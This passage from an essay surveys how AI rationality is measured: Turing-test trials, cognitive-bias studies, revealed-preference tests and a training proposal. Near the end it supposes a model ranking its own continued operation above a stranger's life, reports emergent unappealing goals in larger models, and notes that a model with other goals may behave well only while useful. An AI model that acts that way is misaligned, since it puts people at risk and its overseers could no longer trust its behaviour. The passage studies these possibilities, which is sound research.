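The premise that people fall short is well supported, even if Gigerenzer is right to dispute some of the norms. It is much less clear that a machine has to reason like a person to be comprehensible. Someone who blurts out "10 pence" in the bat-and-ball problem can easily follow the check that brings the total to £1.20, so people can understand better reasoning than their own. Human reasoning is also not especially comprehensible, since psychologists still disagree about what people are doing in the selection task.

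A description of how people reason also doesn't give the designer a single way of answering to copy. In the selection task, the most common response to an abstract rule is to pick the D and the 3, but many people pick the D alone and some get it right. A machine could give the most common answer, reproduce the whole spread of answers, or imitate the people who got it right, and the description gives no reason to prefer any of these. Besold and Uckelman themselves discuss a standard that would help, from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls a way of behaving rational for someone if they would not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Most people who get the bat-and-ball sum wrong would presumably change their answer after seeing it worked out, so Gilboa's standard supports "5 pence" without imposing a norm that people reject.

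Besold and Uckelman also appeal to the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's name for the revulsion people are supposed to feel when a robot looks almost human but not quite. Other researchers have extended the idea to virtual characters whose behaviour doesn't match their appearance. Besold and Uckelman extend it to reasoning, and predict that a perfectly rational machine would fall into the valley almost immediately. They admit in a footnote that the evidence for the valley is inconsistent. Even if it were consistent, a dislike of almost-human faces would not show that people dislike flawless reasoning. A designer can also avoid the valley by making a machine less human-like, since nobody finds a pocket calculator eerie. The machine most at risk would be one that almost succeeds in imitating human reasoning.

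They do exempt pocket calculators because, they say, nobody cares to call a calculator rational or intelligent, so only its results matter. They also exempt AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They concede that this exemption is more problematic, and it is, because AIXI is one of the purest examples of AI's rational agent that anyone has defined. If the argument doesn't apply to systems like AIXI, it covers only machines meant to reason as people do. The claim that such machines should be human-like is then close to a tautology, and the question is which machines belong in that group.

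### What the Turing test rewards

One of Besold and Uckelman's claims, that a perfectly rational machine "would almost certainly fail the Turing test", could be checked by experiment. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes trials whose results first appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The interrogator had a split screen, with a human witness on one side and an AI witness on the other, and gave a verdict after at most five minutes. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, leaving 1,023 games after exclusions.

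A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. At 50 percent, interrogators are doing no better than chance. But they might also score 50 percent by not trying, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

The language models received one of two prompts. The plain one told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

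| System | Win rate with persona | Win rate without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed. Without it, the online participants could not reliably pick out either model, but the undergraduates could. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, in case five minutes was too short. GPT-5 with the persona won 59 percent of its games, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has also passed a three-party test in Finnish, though only 36 participants completed that experiment.

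None of these models is perfectly rational, so the trials don't refute the prediction directly, but they do suggest what is wrong with it. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate gave instructions about character and style, not logic. A machine can reason well and choose not to show it. By Russell and Norvig's definition, a perfectly rational machine whose performance measure was the number of interrogators it fooled would work out what a person would say and say it, even if that was "10 pence".

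There is some support for a narrower version of the prediction, which is that a machine will give itself away if it displays everything it can do. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing off their knowledge. However, only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk, so a machine with flawless judgement about probabilities would seldom have had to reveal it.

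The most awkward result for Besold and Uckelman is that GPT-4.5 beat the people it was up against. They say that Turing tests incorporate how people actually act, but a machine can't act more like people than people do. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of what humans and AI are like. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Passing therefore depends on matching people's expectations of one another, which may differ from how they behave. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, observes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed and whether passing is a sign of intelligence. Jones and Bergen prefer to call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness.

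### Scoring for correctness and for likeness to people

Researchers can score a machine's answers separately for correctness and for likeness to human answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, did this with seven models, using a scheme that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz had devised for GPT-3. They gave each model twelve problems from the psychology of reasoning, including versions of the selection task and the Linda problem, and posed each problem ten times.

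In one item, about 100 children are born each month in hospital A and about 10 in hospital B, and each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. Which hospital is more likely to have a month in which more than 60 percent of the babies are boys? The answer is B. It needs at least 7 boys out of 10, which happens in 176 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of births, or about 17 percent of months. Hospital A needs at least 61 out of 100, which happens in fewer than 2 percent of months. The typical human error is to ignore sample size and say that the two are equally likely.

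These invented answers show how the scheme works:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | "B, because small samples stray further from the average." | "Equally likely, because the chance of a boy is the same in both." |
| **Not human-like** | "B, because boys tend to be born in small hospitals." | "Small samples stray further from the average, so A." |

The answer at the bottom right is similar to one that Google's Bard actually gave. In a version of the selection task about letters and postage, Bard correctly explained why two letters needed turning over, but then gave only one of them as its answer.

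Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's label "human-like" is misleading in one respect, because they apply it to every correct answer with sound reasoning, whether or not people usually give that answer. A model that solved the abstract selection task every time would score as perfectly human-like, although most people fail it. The top row therefore combines how people ought to reason with a mistake they actually make. Measuring likeness in Besold and Uckelman's sense would require comparing the model's whole spread of answers with that of human participants.

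The scores are dated, since the researchers collected the answers in August and September 2023. GPT-4 did best, giving a correct answer with sound reasoning 69 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent for Claude 2, 29 percent for GPT-3.5 and 2.5 percent (three answers out of 120) for the smallest Llama 2 model. The largest Llama 2 model gave no answer 42 percent of the time, and it once responded that the Linda problem contained harmful stereotypes.

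Typical human biases accounted for at most 22 percent of any model's answers (GPT-3.5's), and every model made other errors more often. The same model would also give different answers to the same question. The researchers reworded three of the problems in ways that help people, but this helped most of the models on only one of them. (The classic wordings may have been in the training data.) The models broke the rules of logic and probability in different ways from people, so human error was a poor description of their reasoning as well as a doubtful goal for it.

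Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that advanced large models often give the rational response in tasks about beliefs, while in tasks about preferences, models' responses become more human-like as the models become larger or more advanced. Prompting the models to decide rationally reduces their biases. Models are therefore not moving along a single scale between human-like and correct responses, and designers have some control over which kind a model gives.

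### Machines that stand in for people

For some purposes, machines should reason as people do. A psychologist who wants to try out an experiment before paying participants, for example, needs simulated participants who make the same mistakes real ones would.

Binz and Schulz later built such a simulator, Centaur, with a large team. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how they further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychological experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, all transcribed into ordinary language. Centaur's training score depended only on how well it predicted the participants' responses, right or wrong, and not on how well it predicted the text of the experimenters' instructions.

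The team held back a tenth of the participants to test Centaur. They measured fit by the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. A lower score means a better fit. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. Converting these averages back into probabilities (e^−0.44 is about 0.64) gives roughly 64 percent for Centaur, 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models.

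Centaur's advantage also extended to experiments outside its training data. One changed the story in a familiar decision task from spaceships to magic carpets, and another tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of training. In a task that psychologists use to distinguish two ways of learning, Centaur reproduced the variety among people as well as their average. Some of its simulated participants learned one way, some the other, and some used a mixture of both. In simple economic games, it predicted people's moves correctly 64 percent of the time, but an artificial agent's moves only 35 percent of the time.

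Critics have objected mainly to how the team interprets these results. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the team treats Centaur's success in replicating behaviour as a sign that it has something in common with the mechanisms of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not they came from people. Centaur's failure to predict the artificial agent doesn't answer this objection, since it was trained on human choices. The objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to explain how people think, but less to a psychologist trying out an experiment, who only needs the simulated answers to resemble the real ones.

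### Machines that predict people

A machine that works with people also has to predict what they will do. Besold and Uckelman mention wheelchairs that share control with their users, and such a chair will work badly if it predicts its user's actions wrongly.

Language models without Centaur's extra training have predicted people's choices poorly, tending to assume that people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that participants had already answered. For example, many people would take a certain $5 over a 60 percent chance of $10, even though the gamble has the higher expected value, $6.

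When Liu and colleagues had language models reason step by step before answering, the models mostly predicted that people would take the option with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, and these were closer to what humans had done than its predictions for humans were.

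"More rational" here means closer to maximizing expected value in dollars. Expected utility theory, however, allows the second $5 to matter less to someone than the first. If $5 has a utility of 1 and $10 a utility of 1.6, a 60% chance of $10 is worth 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, so taking the certain $5 is rational. Some of the people whose choices the models mispredicted may therefore have been cautious rather than irrational, but the predictions were still wrong, which is what matters to anyone relying on them.

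People also assume that others choose rationally. In a second task, the models saw which of several sets of objects someone had chosen and had to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices, because both treated the chooser as rational. So "reasoning as people do" is ambiguous in a way that Besold and Uckelman don't consider, since GPT-4o interpreted people's choices very much as people do, but the choices it expected them to make were much less like the ones they made. Liu and colleagues warn that a system that acts rationally can therefore seem human to a human judge without behaving as humans do, which fits the results of the Turing tests.

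Research on newer models has mostly examined the models' own choices rather than their predictions about people, so it doesn't settle whether this gap has closed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models which reason before answering still maximise expected gains unless told to do otherwise, although inducing an emotion in them shifts their choices in the same direction as people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise describes the models it tested as consistent and rational, but not as replicas of human decision-makers. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding of Bini and colleagues that preferences become more human-like in more advanced models, though the choice of tasks may explain the difference. Until researchers resolve this, it seems unwise to substitute an ordinary language model for human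 participants without checking it against real ones.

### Knowing how people reason without copying them

A machine can have an accurate model of human reasoning without reasoning that way itself. In one of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's problems, one person in 10,000 has HIV, and a test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 0.01 percent of healthy people. Among 10,000 people there will be about one true positive and one false one, so a positive result means about a 50 percent chance of infection. An AI medical assistant should arrive at 50 percent, but it should also expect the patient to hear "positive" as near certainty and explain the result in counts of people, which are easier to follow.

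This meets most of the needs Besold and Uckelman began with. The assistant can be comprehensible and respond to the patient's arguments without having to share the patient's mistakes.

Copying human mistakes would defeat the purpose of using a machine to check mathematics. In a computer-checked proof, a program has verified every step against fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that they had finished the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages. But one part was incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing proof in 2004. A program that checks every step would not have accepted the theorem without that part, but a system built to reason as mathematicians do, including their mistakes, might have.

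A description of how people actually think is useful even for automated theorem provers, as Besold and Uckelman point out in a footnote. A machine could produce valid theorems indefinitely, but almost all of them would be dull. Mathematicians want the theorems they actually find interesting, not the ones they ought to find interesting.

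## Instrumental rationality and consistent choice

Instrumental rationality takes an agent's goals as given and judges only how well its actions serve them. This is hard to test without knowing the goals. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner comes with a performance measure, so anyone can score its actions, but a shopper's goals aren't stated. If the shopper comes home with six packets of biscuits, an observer can't tell whether they made a mistake or love biscuits.

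Economists can assess an agent's rationality without knowing its goal by comparing its choices with one another. Someone who will pay a little to have tea instead of coffee, and also pay a little to have coffee instead of tea, is not getting what they most want, whatever that is. Contradictory choices therefore count against an agent whatever its goal, provided the goal stayed the same. Consistent choices show only that they would perfectly serve at least one goal, which may not be the agent's.

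### The axioms and the money pump

The best-known conditions for consistency come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s. They apply to preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities, so a hip operation counts as one. As *Sparks of Rationality* sets them out, there are four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
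- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. A patient who would rather limp for life than accept any risk of dying in surgery, even one in a billion, violates it.

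An agent that obeys all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery and partial recovery to no change. Let full recovery have a utility of 1 and no change a utility of 0. By continuity, the patient is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and some gamble between full recovery and no change. If that gamble gives a 70 percent chance of full recovery, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7. Now suppose an operation has an even chance of full or partial recovery. By independence, replacing the partial recovery with the equally good gamble leaves the operation just as attractive. The operation then amounts to a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of full recovery, which is also its expected utility. Any other lottery over these outcomes reduces to a chance of full recovery in the same way, and the patient prefers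 the higher chance.

This method derives utilities from the patient's preferences without looking inside the patient, which makes it attractive to people who test machines. *STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic rationality for language models, adopts the von Neumann–Morgenstern model partly because a tester needs to specify only the agent's objectives and constraints. It also includes situations in which people reliably break the axioms, since a model that learned from human reasoning may break them too.

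A traditional argument for obeying the axioms, known as the money pump, is that an agent who doesn't will lose money. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for any swap they prefer. They start with tea. A trader charges them a penny to swap the tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. They have their tea back but are three pence poorer, and the trader can start again.

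Someone who foresees the third swap in a money pump can refuse the first, so intransitive preferences leave a person open to loss without guaranteeing it. A language model that handles each request separately, with no record of earlier ones, is less able to notice that it is being exploited. Andrews reports in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), found language models directly exploitable through both intransitive preferences and incoherent probabilities. Incoherent probabilities allow a bettor to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee the model a loss.

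### Reading preferences from purchases

The axioms cover every comparison an agent could make, but a tester sees only a few. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat found a method that works with only a few. The method uses purchases, because someone who buys one bundle of goods has turned down all the other bundles they could have afforded.

Suppose a shopper spends £10 on each of two trips, buying only tea and biscuits. The first number in each pair is the packets of tea and the second is the packets of biscuits.

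| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On the first trip, the shopper could have bought (4, 2) for £8 and spent the other £2 on one more packet of biscuits. They bought (2, 4) instead, so they apparently prefer it to (4, 2). On the second trip, they could have bought (2, 4) for £8 and had £2 to spare, but they bought (4, 2). No fixed taste for tea and biscuits can explain both purchases if the shopper prefers more to less.

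This shopper violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). An agent that chooses x when it could have afforded y reveals a preference for x over y. It can also reveal a preference through a chain. If it reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, it indirectly reveals a preference for x over z. GARP requires that an agent that has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, never buys y when x would have cost strictly less.

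Afriat's theorem is that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best that the agent could afford. The proof turns on finding a utility u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for what an extra pound was worth at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

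For the tea and biscuits, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Since both λs are positive, the first inequality implies that the second bundle is worse than the first, and the second inequality implies the opposite, so no numbers satisfy both.

GARP either holds or fails, and one careless purchase in fifty is enough to violate it, so economists also use a graded measure, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). They multiply each budget by a factor e, between 0 and 1, before working out what the agent could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Our shopper's CCEI is 0.8. The bundle they turned down costs £8, which is less than the reduced budget at any higher e but equal to it at 0.8, where the contradiction disappears.

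A trader could exploit the shopper by buying (4, 2) for £8 at the first prices and selling it to them for £10 at the second, then doing the reverse with (2, 4), making £4 on £20 of sales. This suggests that the shopper is wasting a fifth of their money, but Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has questioned the usual interpretations of the index. The index also has a technical flaw. If the second bundle had been (4, 3), bought for £11, the shopper would still contradict themselves, because (2, 4) would have cost only £8. But (4, 3) would have cost exactly £10 on the first trip, so even the slightest reduction in that budget would make it unaffordable and remove the contradiction. The CCEI would then be 1, the same score that consistent choices receive. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids such ties, as long as the agent always spends its whole budget.

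On both trips, the shopper bought more of whichever good was more expensive, so perhaps they treat a high price as a sign of quality. If so, expensive tea and cheap tea are different goods to them, and their choices don't contradict each other. The same freedom to distinguish between options lets a utility function over complete histories fit any behaviour. A consistency test can therefore rule out behaviour only after someone has decided which differences between two situations may matter to the agent.

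### Language models make their choices

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a series of budgets to spend in four domains: risk, time, food, and sharing with others. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reran similar tasks on four later models and describes two of the tasks. In the risk task, the agent divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into payoffs at different rates. In the social task, it divides the points between itself and a randomly matched partner. Changing the conversion rates is equivalent to changing the prices of goods.

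GPT-3.5's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of the people Chen and colleagues tested in parallel. Its preferences also varied less than theirs. The scores stayed high when the researchers made the model's output more random or gave it an age and gender, but they changed with the wording of the choice. According to Andrews, Wen's *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (2025) found that giving a model a professional role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

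The score of 0.997 is more impressive if the test was easy to fail. If prices stay fixed while the budget grows, no way of spending the whole budget can violate GARP. Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, though enough for their purposes. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analyse a harder test in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP throughout, and the average CCEI was 0.870. GPT-3.5 didn't take that test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

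*Sparks of Rationality* tests the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, the researchers asked a model to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then asked again with the options reversed. A model failed if its choice depended on the order or if it called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they asked it to choose between each pair from a set of three options. Some options were moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life or staying silent while someone dies. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain against a gamble between $30 and $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five. A consistent model switches its choice at most once. For independence, they checked whether the model kept its preference when both options gained the same extra chance of $10.

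Models that reason before answering met the requirements more often than models that don't, across several families and sizes. Models without reasoning often failed basic requirements, and the researchers conclude that there is no sound basis for using them in economic settings. Inducing emotions in the models lowered their scores modestly, and stronger emotions lowered them more.

The continuity and independence tests, however, are not quite tests of preference. In the examples for both, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so that the researchers could be sure how it ranked the amounts. With that instruction, the gamble between $30 and $10 becomes worth taking once the chance of $30 passes 50 percent, and any other switching point is wrong. Calculating how to reach a given goal is a fair test of instrumental rationality, but it doesn't show that the model has steady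 preferences of its own. The completeness and transitivity tests come closer to showing that, because their prompts need not specify a goal.

Language models can also fail completeness by giving an answer that isn't one of the options, which people seldom do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a completeness index as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. If a model choosing between A and B gives A a probability of 0.6, B a probability of 0.3 and everything else 0.1, the index is 0.9. A model that always picks the first option could score 1 on this index and still fail the completeness test in *Sparks of Rationality*.

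An agent's beliefs and preferences might also each be consistent but conflict with each other. Suppose that on Monday a ticket paying £5 if it rains costs £1, and one paying £5 if it stays dry costs £2. A gambler with £10 buys two rain tickets and four dry ones. If extra money matters less to the gambler the more they have, this makes sense only if they think dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. The next Monday the prices are swapped, and the gambler, now with £100, buys 40 rain tickets and 20 dry ones. That makes sense only if they think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The purchases satisfy GARP, because the gambler couldn't have afforded the second bundle on the first Monday, but no single belief about Monday weather explains both.

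The economists Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition that purchases must meet to reveal one belief and one utility function. Andrews could find no study that had applied it, or anything closely related, to the purchases of a language model. In the nearest study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and checked whether those probabilities could account for the models' decisions. Often the probabilities could not fully do so, which suggests that a model's stated beliefs aren't always the ones it acts on.

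### Simple minds and high scores

Animals sometimes look more rational than people by these standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject low offers as unfair. In a version by Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, chimpanzees almost always accepted any offer above zero.

Stanovich argued in 2013 that animals can choose more consistently than people because the axioms of rational choice are easier to obey with a simpler mind. People notice more about a choice than the axioms allow for. A polite guest offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one if a large slice is also on the plate. Adding the large slice reverses the guest's preference between the other two, which shouldn't happen if the guest has consistent preferences over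 cake. A rat would take the biggest slice every time, so its preferences would stay consistent. People also choose things for what they symbolise, and they have preferences about which preferences to have, which can conflict with what they want at the moment.

Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, objects to this argument's assumption that natural selection normally produces consistent choice, so that only human inconsistency needs a special explanation. Researchers have also observed inconsistent rankings in other animals, and have suggested plausible ways these could help an animal survive and reproduce. A bird, for example, might rank two feeding sites one way when hungry and the other way when full. Counting the bird's hunger as part of the option makes its rankings consistent again. Zilhão accepts that such redefinitions work, but warns that making them systematically risks making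 the claim of consistency trivial.

The chimpanzees are also weak evidence because someone who always turns down less than a third of the reward is still choosing consistently. That person violates the assumption that players care only about getting as much of the reward as possible, which is not one of the axioms. So neither the ultimatum game nor the wider record supports a general ranking of animals above people. Stanovich's point about the cake still holds, because it doesn't depend on evidence from animals. An agent that attends to more features of a situation has more ways to contradict itself on a test that counts only some of them.

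A machine can get a high score without any judgement. A three-line program that always spends half its budget on each good will have a CCEI of exactly 1, however many budgets it faces, because the rule maximises a utility function. That is higher than the scores of nearly all of the 154 people. GPT-3.5 wasn't that simple, since the wording of the choice affected its decisions. But a fairly crude rule for dividing points could still produce its near-perfect score, so the score doesn't show that the model chose more wisely than people did.

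A low score is just as ambiguous. The guest's choice of cake depends on manners, and a model's choice may depend on which option came first. Most people would call manners a good reason and sensitivity to order a defect, but an index based only on the options treats them alike.

### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using the same tests in training. A developer would generate thousands of artificial choice problems, have the model answer them, calculate a penalty such as 1 − CCEI, and train the model to bring the penalty towards zero. The advantage is that nobody has to supply correct answers, since the penalty is calculated only from the model's own choices. Because the theorem holds in both directions, a model that satisfies GARP on a set of choices will also pass every other test of utility maximisation on those choices.

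Andrews describes the procedure but doesn't test it. The program that always spends half its money on each good would incur no penalty, so a model could presumably settle on a similar rule. Andrews says the penalties should supplement other training signals and never replace them. The procedure also penalizes a model for answering differently when someone rewords a problem. That will often be right, but the model would also learn to ignore wording that carries a useful hint, like the surgeon's "90 percent survive". The penalty applies within a role, so a model may choose differently as a pensioner and as a fund manager without being inconsistent.

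Aguiar and Kashaev raise further doubts about the penalty. It might interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and the CCEI is very sensitive to the design of the test. They instead trained a model on examples of consistent choices. The model, Amazon's Chronos-2, predicts how quantities such as sales will change over time and is not a language model. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 purchases. For each purchase, a program drew random bundles that used up the budget until one was consistent with that shopper's earlier purchases. They trained Chronos-2 on 40,000 of these shoppers and used the rest to check its progress.

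Then they tested the model on the 154 real people. Given someone's first 35 choices and the later prices, it predicted what that person would buy next. Training on artificial shoppers reduced its error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next five, ten or fifteen choices.

This result is surprising because most of these people were inconsistent, while the artificial shoppers never were. It doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that language models predict people badly by assuming they maximise their average winnings. GARP allows any stable taste, including a taste for caution, and people's tastes are apparently stable enough for consistency to be a useful rough description of how they shop. The experiment doesn't show that training makes a model's own choices more consistent, since Chronos-2 predicted purchases rather than making them.

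### Measuring the distance from the best answer

If a tester does know the goal, there is no need to rely on consistency. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measure how far a model falls short of the best it could do. They call the shortfall rational value risk:

risk = E[U(answers of a perfectly rational strategy)] − E[U(answers the model gives)]

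E is the average over questions and answers, and U scores each answer from 0 to 1. Qian and He distinguish two faults. A model may have learned the wrong values, or it may have learned the right ones and still fail to produce the answers that serve them best. They call only the second fault irrational.

On mathematics and programming problems, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The perfectly rational strategy is always correct, so the risk is the share of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had a risk of 0.042 on school arithmetic problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems from the MathArena collection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a risk of 0.431 on the competition problems.

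It is odd to call all of this irrationality, since a student who can't solve an olympiad problem lacks ability or knowledge and may be pursuing the right answer as well as anyone could. Qian and He formally define the perfectly rational strategy as the best that any setting of the model's internal parameters could achieve. In their experiments, they use a perfect score instead, which a small model might not reach under any setting.

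Conversation has no answer key, so a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, stood in for perfect rationality. A judge compared each answer with one that people had preferred, and awarded 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the stand-in averaged 0.713 on a set of conversations called UltraFeedback. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.504, so its risk, the gap between its average and the stand-in's, was 0.208 (the averages are rounded). Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.122.

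These figures measure the distance to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and we don't know how far that model is from perfect rationality. On another set of conversations, Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of −0.002 when it acted as its own judge. A negative risk means doing better than the stand-in for perfect rationality, which nothing can outdo by definition. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the stand-in evidently isn't an upper limit. Qian and He suspect that models favour their own answers, since the risk was generally smaller when models judged themselves. A similar worry applies to using one DeepSeek model to judge another.

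The comparisons between versions of one model are more informative, because the stand-in is the same for each. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released it after each of three stages of training. In the first it learned to imitate good answers, in the second to favour the better of two answers, and in the third it earned rewards for answers that a program could check. These are the risks for the version with 8 billion parameters:

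| Test | Imitation | Preferred answers | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (conversation) | 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.602 |
| MathArena (competitions) | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

Training in values reduced the shortfall, mostly at the second stage, but made almost no difference on the hardest problems. This would be expected if the remaining shortfall on those problems came mainly from a lack of ability.

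Some of the shortfall seems to come from the model failing to use ability it has. When Qian and He had a model answer the same problem several times and took the most common answer, its risk fell. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, risk fell from 0.451 with 2 answers to 0.212 with 32. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, and it had scored worse with fewer answers because its answers varied. Longer reasoning also helped, up to a point. On the same problems, Llama's risk rose from 0.344 with no randomness in its sampling to 0.530 at the highest setting tried, although Qian and He say that this randomness hardly matters.

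When the goal is known, one can measure how much inconsistency reduces performance. But a consistent model can still fail. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, taking a vote among its answers will not help.

### Consistent about what?

An agent with terrible goals can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. If a model consistently ranked its own continued operation above a stranger's life, no money pump would work on it and none of its purchases would reveal the problem. Andrews reports that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found something similar in *Utility Engineering* (2025). The larger models they tested largely satisfied the axioms, and values became more coherent as models got larger, but some of the goals that emerged were unappealing.

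How coherent those values are is still in dispute. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar stress-tested models' preferences further in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) and, according to Andrews, still found a good deal of incoherence. This matters because a utility function inferred from a model's choices predicts its future choices only if the model is reasonably coherent. Coherence also makes any bad goals more worrying, since a coherent model will pursue them more effectively.

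Consistent choices also don't establish that an agent has goals. A program that spends half its money on each good maximises a utility function, but it isn't trying to get anything. With language models, it can be hard to tell what a choice expresses. In one transcript from *Sparks of Rationality*, the small model Qwen3-4B had to say whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model's reasoning wavered but ended with the conclusion that "Indifferent" was probably the right answer, because it couldn't receive money. It then answered $30. A scorer would record a preference for more money, which fits the model's other choices even though almost nothing in its reasoning is consistent with that preference.

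In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the goal of moving through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. One could say that the model had come to want keys or that it had a habit of treating them as useful, since its moves fit both descriptions.

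Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour can't settle such questions, because a model that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a model with quite different goals may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. They therefore also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. From this they recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map, including some that were wrong on the real grid.

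## Epistemic rationality and accurate belief

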